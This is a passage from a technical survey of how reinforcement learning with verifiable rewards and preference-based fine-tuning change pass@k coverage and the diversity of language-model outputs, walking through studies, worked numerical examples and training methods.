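Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, they examined problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning. Among the hardest problems left, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. Programming offers another check, because a guess almost never passes a full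 set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection on a larger scale. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked by hand some of its judgments on the hardest problems.

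Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the *DAPO* team had trained from it. The base model caught up when measured by ordinary pass@k, but by CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems are newer than the base model's training data. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, another school competition, and absent on Minerva. They suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers differ too much from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

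They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of responses reason soundly. The average reward is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Sound responses get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49 = +1.0, and flawed ones get −0.43. The proof assumes large groups and covers only problems the model already solves in some of its rollouts, so it doesn't show whether coverage grows.

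This objection is reasonable for AIME, where lucky answers seem to have inflated the base model's score, but it can't explain the crossover in programming. The size of the effect also depends on the judge, which had to reject incomplete as well as wrong reasoning, so a base model that skips steps loses credit for problems it may be able to solve.

### Would longer training reverse the loss?

*ProRL* (2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that researchers usually stop training after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to discover anything new. It trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model and the optimizer. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

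By contrast, coverage fell further with every extra 150 steps in the longer GRPO run by Yue and colleagues. However, that run lasted 450 steps, which is short by *ProRL*'s standard, and it used no resets.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage theory in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. In the first stage, training reinforces good answers that the model already samples often, while the probability of a better but rare answer hardly changes. In the second, the common good answers have replaced most of the wrong ones, so their reward is no longer above average, and the rare answer can start to become more likely.

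Suppose a common answer gets a reward of 0.5, a rare answer 1 and wrong answers 0. While wrong answers are frequent, the common answer's reward is above average, so it gains probability. When the policy gives the common answer 98 percent of the time, the rare one 1.5 percent and wrong answers 0.5 percent, the average reward is 0.505. The common answer's reward is now below average, so training shifts probability from it to the rare one.

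The second stage depends on the rare answer receiving a higher reward than the common one. Under a pass-or-fail check, two correct answers both receive 1, which is never below the average, so the update never penalises the common one. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratios in the update make equal rewards unequal in practice. But these ratios equal 1 at the first update on a batch, and clipping limits their effect after that. The theory is more convincing for methods of solving a problem than for answers. If a common method succeeds 70 percent of the time and a rare one 95 percent, the rare method receives a higher reward on average, and a long training run could come to favour it.

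Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems. They compared GRPO with GRPO-N, a version that penalises below-average responses without reinforcing good ones. The table shows pass@256 in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | GRPO-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

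GRPO reduced coverage on academic questions unlike its training problems, but not on the three mathematics competitions. GRPO-N preserved or raised coverage on all four benchmarks, with almost the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO. These results don't confirm the two stages, because the training curves track accuracy and entropy, which collapsed under GRPO, but not coverage. Direct confirmation would require measuring coverage during a single run and finding that it falls and then recovers.

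### Curricula for problems the base model fails

When every rollout fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so longer training may not help with the hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine reinforcement learning with a small number of worked solutions. They repeat three steps three times:

1. They sample 256 responses to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
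2. They pick 20 to 43 problems that the model solves only rarely or just fails to solve. A stronger model writes solutions to these, and the model in training learns from them.
3. They choose a range of difficulty that still includes enough solvable problems and train on it with GRPO.

Across five models and three benchmarks, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

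These gains don't show that reinforcement learning alone extends coverage, because each model also saw between 60 and 103 solutions from a stronger model, and the comparison has no model trained only on those solutions. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that judged solutions for Wen and colleagues solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first try here, perhaps because a length limit cut off its answers or they had the wrong format. Training that fixed such a fault would raise pass@256 without teaching the model any mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH500.

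### When a gain on one problem costs another

Pass@k on a problem depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on their variety. Coverage can fall only if that total falls on some problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that no problem's chance of success ever goes down if each problem has its own table of probabilities and updates follow the exact gradient. A crossover therefore requires either sampling noise or updates on one problem that interfere with another.

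In Liu's model, problems share a fixed set of strategies, and training shifts probability between them. Suppose eight of ten problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other two only with strategy B. If the policy uses A 90 percent of the time, its average accuracy is 74 percent, and it solves nearly every problem within 64 attempts (pass@64). If training raises its use of A to 99 percent, accuracy increases to 79 percent, but pass@64 drops to 89 percent because the policy uses B in only one attempt in a hundred.

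Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. A crossover in pass@k is certain only if the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If the policy in the example had started by using A 10 percent of the time, using A more would have helped on the hardest problems without reducing coverage.

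A good general strategy can also remove the conflict. In one of Liu's examples, a policy that mixes two specialised strategies solves three problems 96, 94 and 50 percent of the time. Switching to a third, general strategy changes these rates to 96, 96 and 100 percent, so no problem's success rate falls.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't extend what a language model can solve. Liu's theoretical model assumes this conclusion, because its set of strategies never changes. The theorem explains how accuracy and coverage can conflict, but it can't show whether real training ever produces a new strategy.

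### Overtraining on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the loss of coverage tends to come late. (The lead author is not the Chen who studied random rewards.) They start from how much pass@k improves when a problem's chance of success p rises slightly. This is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k:

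k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. A problem with p = 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost 1. So once a model gets one of eight rollouts right, further training on that problem can make it more reliable but can hardly improve its pass@256. Such updates, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining, continue to concentrate the policy without improving coverage.

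One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is 1/8. A problem with p = 0.005 still produces at least one success in about 4 percent of groups, but its pass@256 is only 72 percent. So although most problems with a success have a pass@256 close to 100 percent, some do not.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. The share of groups with seven or eight correct responses grew from 16 to 64 percent, so more and more of the training was on problems the model had nearly mastered. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

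They then trained separate models, each only on groups with a particular number of successes. Training only on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on groups with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

Chen and colleagues couldn't use GRPO for this experiment, because its advantages are zero when every response fails. They instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1, so that training lowered the probability of whatever the model had just tried. The experiment therefore changed both the choice of problems and the mix of rewards and penalties, since groups with no successes contain only penalties while groups with eight contain only rewards. The benefit may come from the penalties rather than from choosing unsolved problems, especially since GRPO-N preserved coverage with penalties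 on problems of all kinds.

The model could solve many of the problems in these groups with enough attempts. If it has a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will still fail 87 percent of the time.

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gives each problem a weight according to how much it could still add to coverage:

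1. The training program samples eight responses and counts the successes.
2. It works out which values of p are plausible given that count, treating all values as equally likely beforehand.
3. It averages k(1 − p)^(k−1) over those values, with k = 16. The result is the problem's weight: 6.00 for no successes, 2.09 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three.
4. It skips problems with four or more successes and collects others until it has 512 for an update.
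5. In the update, rewards for correct responses count only 30 percent as much as penalties for wrong ones.

The table compares BBG with W-RF, a method that also reduces the weight of rewards but trains on every problem. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5, 96.2 | 76.5, 94.4 | 74.0, 96.6 | 75.6, 96.6 |
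| OlympiadBench | 28.5, 78.5 | 38.5, 73.7 | 36.3, 77.4 | 37.1, 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4, 80.9 | 38.9, 77.9 | 36.0, 79.4 | 37.1, 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4, 53.3 | 9.7, 53.3 | 9.1, 53.3 | 9.9, 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in accuracy and brought coverage back to the base model's level. It clearly exceeded that level only on AIME 2025, by three problems out of 30. Stopping W-RF after five epochs recovered much of the lost coverage on the first three benchmarks. Each method was run once, on one 7B model, so small differences between them mean little.

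Some theory supports the advice to spend less effort on easy problems. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* treats reasoning as a chain of likely and unlikely steps and proves that RLVR makes a model favour a few likely paths and lose rare but crucial ones. In this setting, rejecting easy problems or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the rare paths.

### Evidence from frontier mathematics

Nearly all of these experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest current systems can do far more. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", Retraction Watch, October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October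 2026).

No one had published solutions to these problems, so the model can't have been repeating solutions from its training data. This rules out any claim that models trained in today's ways can only reproduce known reasoning. But Yue and colleagues claim something different, that a base model would find the same solutions with enough attempts. Testing that here would require giving the base model many attempts at each of the same problems. Outsiders can't make that comparison because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model. Better pretraining, worked solutions, reinforcement learning and more computation per problem could all have contributed to the model's success.

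Even with access to the base model, the test might be inconclusive. If the base model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a particular proof, no one could run enough attempts to find it. If training then made that proof likely, it would in practice have given the model a new ability, even though the base model could technically have written the proof.

### What a fall in pass@k proves

A model's pass@k can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, because the score combines gains and losses. Chen and colleagues counted the two separately on 976 problems from three benchmarks. After 20 epochs, their model solved 38 problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, and failed 152 that the base model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting such losses alongside the final score, because a rise in average accuracy can hide them.

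Luck accounts for some of these changes. If a model's chance of solving a problem hasn't changed and only one of 512 attempts is correct, half of them made before training and half after, the correct attempt is equally likely to come from either half. With five correct attempts, the chance that all five come after training is 3 percent. The losses are much better established than the gains, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more correct attempts before training, while only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had that many after it.

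A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails every attempt in a test. If it solves a problem in 0.5 percent of attempts, it has a 28 percent chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. Even when all 256 fail, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. The model may still solve the problem with more attempts, at a higher temperature or after a hint.

Differences in how studies test a model can be as large as the effects they measure. Yao and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 46.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 before any further training. Chen and colleagues got 53.3 percent for the same model. They counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, which may explain some of the difference. In their study, GRPO lowered the score to 46.7 percent, the same score that Yao and colleagues measured before training.

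A fall in coverage in one training run doesn't show that reinforcement learning must reduce coverage. In theorem proving, where a lucky guess can't pass the checker, the models that He and colleagues trained solved more theorems within 32 attempts than the model did before this training. A large, repeatable fall does show that the trained model has become less likely to solve certain problems under the test conditions. In that case, anyone who can sample and check hundreds of answers would solve more problems with the base model or an earlier checkpoint.

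## Why chat models trained on human preferences give similar answers

Users noticed a lack of variety in chat models years before researchers argued about pass@k. A program can't check the answers to many requests, such as those for a story or advice, so developers rely on people's preferences instead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows three responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. All three are about a Dr. Amelia and her elderly or ailing father or grandmother.

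RLHF usually relies on policy gradients, so the feedback loop between sampling and reinforcement is an obvious possible cause of similar answers. The other kinds of training that chat models go through could also contribute, and the human preferences themselves may favour some answers over others.

### The 2022 observations and their correction

In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, described the effect in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its text-davinci-002, which follows instructions.

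When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers. Slight changes to the prompt usually left 97 the most likely number, but an entirely different prompt often produced a new one, whose probability was roughly 10 to 70 percent. Describing the number as the roll of a fair die didn't even out the distribution, but it became fairly flat when the prompt imitated a Python programming session.

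Janus also asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, and almost every reply was that there is no one answer to this question. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the reply usually still ended in nearly the same way. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense.

Janus blamed RLHF, then corrected the post after several credible sources reported that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly.

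A follow-up post by other researchers at Conjecture also tested code-davinci-002, the model's actual base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On Janus's first prompt, the RLHF model did not settle on 97. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, and the ranking varied between prompts. The researchers said they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, and suggested that the KL penalty might even protect against it.

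Janus's evidence was thin because it came from a handful of prompts, nearly all asking for a random number. One commenter objected that the entropy of the next token can miss the problem, since a model whose stories all end in a wedding party may still have many words to choose from at every step. Janus had also cited a clear case involving human feedback. OpenAI had trained a summarisation model too hard against its reward model, and it wrote summaries to a single template, including the misspelling "postponees".

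### Early comparisons of training stages

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods of summarising Reddit posts in a controlled experiment with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model to reproduce about 120,000 example summaries. The second trained the SFT model further using PPO with a KL penalty and a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. The third was best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

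Researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from an SFT model and another 16 from an RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike in both wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which checks whether texts contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. In this comparison, best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as SFT summaries, or more so, although they were chosen using the same reward model. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety, so the optimisation may contribute to it. But they didn't include best-of-16 when they compared summaries of the same post, where the loss was large.

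A stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post less varied. This is surprising because the penalty pulls the policy towards the more varied SFT model. Later, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a stronger penalty increased variety on their tasks. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. They compared RLHF only with SFT, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

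Researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI followed a series of models through each step of fine-tuning in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They distinguished the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from that of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This finding supports the commenter's objection about the wedding parties.

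### Measurements on current models

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It studies Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a copy after every training stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or new rollouts. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

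The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

In both chat versions, SFT removed the most diversity and RLVR changed it little. For Think, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This training typically restored about 40 percent of the diversity Think had lost.

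The change was clearest in fiction. A set of 16 stories from the base model contained effectively 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet Think's stories used more varied phrases than the base model's. A language model used as a judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better.

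As with entropy, part of the loss of diversity comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and less than 10 percent on one of two programming tests.

*The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026; not the Liu who proved the theorem about strategies and coverage) attributes the similarity of chat models' answers more to DPO than to SFT. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share of questions on which all ten amounted to the same answer. For a chat model built on Mistral-7B, that share was 0 percent in the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then 0.776, so the final model still had about two-thirds of the base model's token entropy. *LLM Probability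 Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) also reports that alignment training substantially reduces the number of plausible next steps.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In Liu's tests, the chat version of Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers to 28.5 percent of questions, while its base model did so for 1.0 percent. Tulu 3, whose developers also used DPO, gave uniform answers to only 0.5 percent, so DPO doesn't always produce them. The share also depends on the rule for treating two answers as the same. In one test, comparing word pairs gave a share of 40 percent, and comparing numerical representations of meaning gave 79 percent.

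Uniform answers also make errors harder to detect. A common way to check a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If the answers agree even when they are wrong, this check can't reveal the mistakes.

### Testing the rival causes

The policy-gradient loop works only when the training program samples from the policy it is training. SFT and DPO use fixed examples, so the loop can't have caused the losses of diversity at those stages of Olmo 3's training. Researchers can test for the loop by training on-policy with equal rewards for all good answers. When GX-Chen and colleagues did this, nearly every ordinary run settled on one of two integers.

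RL-Zero kept 93 percent of its diversity, which is unsurprising because training barely changed how well the models did. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model. The result therefore doesn't show that the loop hardly matters in practice. On the same problems, the Instruct model's RLVR stage removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. This loss came from training with a verifiable reward, as we would expect from the loop.

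Testing whether narrow SFT data makes answers more similar would require training copies of one base model on the same number of examples from, say, one, two and ten sources. Karouzos and colleagues come close by comparing Think and Instruct, but those datasets differ in more than their number of sources, and Instruct started from an already narrowed model. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) also gives evidence that SFT reduces diversity. Pass@k fell quickly during SFT while single-attempt accuracy rose, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore pass@k.

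However, SFT doesn't always make a model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that SFT can bring a model closer to the data's diversity whether it starts out too varied or not varied enough. The risk therefore comes from training on examples that lack variety. Human preferences can narrow the examples, and so the model, without any reinforcement learning. This may have happened with text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated samples.

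*The Price of Format* (2025) suggests another cause, the chat template, the fixed layout that marks user and assistant turns. Researchers can test this by sending a model the same request with and without the template. Janus's results with random numbers fit this idea, because the imitation Python session worked much less well when Janus put it inside a chat.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

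Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who compare responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is how good response y really is, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β becomes

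π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If two responses are equally good, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is the base model's ratio raised to the power γ. With no bias, γ is 1, and a response that was ten times as likely as another stays ten times as likely. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 100 to one. If α is three times β, γ is 4 and the ratio becomes 10,000 to one. The bias therefore acts as a tie-breaker, which matters most for requests such as jokes, where many responses are about equally good.

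To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

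But equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and base models may assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better text. A stricter test would ask people to compare two equally clear responses with the same content, one phrased conventionally and the other unusually. The estimates also can't simply be inserted into the formula for the best policy to predict how much a model will narrow, because they use likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

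Zhang and colleagues stress that typicality bias would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. It would also affect Xiao and colleagues' preference-matching RLHF, which would reproduce the raters' preference for familiar text. But it can't explain a loss of variety under RLVR, because no one rates the responses there.

### Asking for several answers at once

To get more varied answers without further training, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses and their probabilities in a single prompt. In their example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee produced the same joke each time, while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes. They argue that a narrowed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set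 of answers.

In creative writing, this method, called verbalized sampling, produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. Direct requests to name a US state mostly returned a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet listed were much closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

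Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers at once as well as their probabilities, so the probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers to a simple question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8 percent of the valid ones after the plain request and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Much of this gap came from where the instruction was placed. In the user's message, the plain request scored 92.8 percent and verbalized sampling 87.2 percent, while in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) they scored 76.3 and 77.6 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities helped slightly in the user's message and by six points in the system prompt.

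Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore the lost diversity on their own. But they tested only one such change, stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and left diversity almost unchanged. Verbalized sampling shows that a model can still produce answers that it hardly ever gives to a direct request.

Training meant to preserve diversity may still not give users the kind of variety they want. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that even in models trained this way, stories became more uniform in their openings and emotional arcs.

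### Bland answers and likely answers

In everyday speech, a safe answer is a bland or cautious one that is unlikely to offend anyone. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview by the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes text that all sounds like "ChatGPTese" and models that refuse to write poems without rhymes. It is also safe in this sense to reply that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real.

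A reward model can favour such answers in at least two ways. One is typicality bias. If two equally correct responses differ by 0.1 in log-likelihood per token, an α of 0.57 gives the more familiar one an extra reward of 0.057. If the reward model had the same scale as the ratings, even this small extra reward would matter. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the best policy would multiply the odds of the familiar response by e^(0.057/0.05), or about three.

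Averaging ratings from people who disagree can also favour cautious answers. Suppose three people rate an unusual joke 5, 5 and 1, and all rate a mild joke 4. The mild joke has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.7, although two of the three people prefer the unusual one. A reward model trained on average ratings would score the mild joke higher, while one trained on pairwise comparisons would score the unusual one higher.

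Policy-gradient training makes likely answers gain on rare ones even when all of them earn the same reward. If the bland answer earns more reward, however, the best policy also favours it, and sampling larger groups of answers or using a natural gradient would not help. Developers would have to change the preference data or the reward model. To tell which bias is present, they could score a model's common and rare answers with the reward model used in training. Consistently higher scores for the common answers would suggest that the bias comes from the reward, while equal scores would suggest that it comes from the training process.

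The two biases can conflict. If a cautious reply is rare in the base model, the loop works against it until higher rewards have made it common, then helps it replace the alternatives. Developers sometimes want this result, for example when a model should refuse a dangerous request every time.

### Does predictability help a model plan?

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defends some of this uniformity, arguing that a model can write a long, coherent text only if it can largely predict what it will write later. Each random choice may lead to text that the model continues badly, and the risk adds up. With a 0.1 percent chance of a serious slip at each token, a 1,000-token response has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. A model can lower this risk by steering towards passages it knows how to continue.

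The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from base models and from versions trained on human preferences. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used similarly varied phrases overall. In the preference-trained models, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60 percent of responses on average. Unlike the base models' responses, these responses repeated whole phrases word for word and in the same order, with freer text in between. The researchers call the repeated phrases anchor spans.

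The preference-trained models also gave the most likely next token in their own text an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. A linear classifier could predict tokens up to three positions beyond the next one from the internal activations of a preference-trained Llama 2 model, and was more accurate than with the base model. This result is consistent with planning, but repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not a model plans it, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge.

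Their appeal to coherence also explains only part of the uniformity they observed. It can account for low entropy late in a response, but not for Dr. Amelia appearing in every story. A model that plans ahead needs to be able to predict the rest of its current response, but it doesn't need to use the same plan every time. It could choose at random among ten outlines in its first sentence and then follow the chosen one closely, which would make each response predictable from then on while the stories still varied.

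### Measuring lost responses under PPO

A sample of 16 responses can't show whether the missing alternatives are uncommon or practically gone. *Escaping Policy Contraction* (2026) addresses this with the support retention ratio, which is the share of responses sampled from the SFT model that still have a non-negligible probability under the policy after reinforcement learning. If 60 of 100 do, the ratio is 0.6.

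The ratio needs a cutoff for "non-negligible", and response length makes that cutoff harder to choose. If training lowers the probability of every token in a 200-token response by 5 percent, the whole response becomes about 28,000 times less likely, even though no single token has changed much. Some of the lost responses will be poor ones that training was supposed to remove, and others may survive in different words. A low ratio therefore shows that the policy has moved away from the SFT model's texts, but not necessarily that it has lost useful ideas.

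The same paper proposes Contraction-Aware PPO (CaPPO), which treats reward, entropy and closeness to the reference model as three separate goals. At each update, the training program computes a gradient for each goal and finds the shortest weighted average of the three. A small step along that vector doesn't worsen any of the goals. For example, with two goals whose gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the result is (0.2, 0.6), which improves both equally. A controller also steers token entropy towards a target.

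In tests with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and three preference datasets, CaPPO raised the support retention ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with PPO, so 20 to 30 more of every 100 responses from the SFT model kept a meaningful probability. CaPPO's win rate in comparisons was also 2 to 4 percentage points higher. If these results hold up, PPO loses at least some variety unnecessarily, since the CaPPO models gave better answers while keeping more of the alternatives. But CaPPO still trains on the same preferences, so if raters favour familiar text, it can't correct for that.

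## Training methods that reward rare success or variety

Entropy control, clipping and KL penalties restrain the update. Other methods instead change what earns a reward, or where the model searches for answers. UCPO, the unlikeliness reward and MARA give a correct response more credit the less likely it is. Researchers have also tried rewarding groups of responses, learning mainly from mistakes, adding a bonus for new answers, training towards a distribution of good answers, and giving the model the start of a solution.

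### Crediting a group for any success

In pass@k training, k responses share a reward of 1 if at least one of them is correct. A failed attempt costs little when another attempt in its group succeeds, which should leave more room for unusual attempts. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, compute the advantages as follows:

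1. The training program samples N responses to a problem and checks each one.
2. It considers every possible group of k responses. A group scores 1 if it contains a correct response and 0 otherwise.
3. It computes each group's advantage as in GRPO.
4. It gives each response the average advantage of all the groups that include it.

The program can compute the advantages without listing the groups. If w of the N responses are wrong, the share of groups that succeed is R = 1 − C(w, k)/C(N, k), and each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − R)/√(R(1 − R)). The table shows the total positive advantage for a problem with eight responses and k = 4.

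| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 0 |

GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the model solves half the time, while pass@4 training gives the most weight to problems that it solves a quarter of the time. When at least five of the eight responses to a problem are correct, every group of four includes a correct response, so pass@4 training on that problem stops.

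With a pass-or-fail reward, pass@k training still gives all correct responses to a problem the same advantage, and all wrong responses share a different one. Each problem's update is therefore the GRPO update multiplied by a factor, which is 0.38 when one response is correct and 0.12 when four are. This changes how much each problem counts but doesn't favour a rare correct answer over a common one. Pass@k training slows the feedback loop between sampling and reinforcement and ends it earlier.

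Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table shows pass@1 and pass@k in percent.

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7, 10.1 | 10.9, 21.6 |
| Ordinary | 12.9, 21.3 | 45.2, 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9, 29.8 | 44.5, 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8, 40.6 | 46.8, 57.9 |

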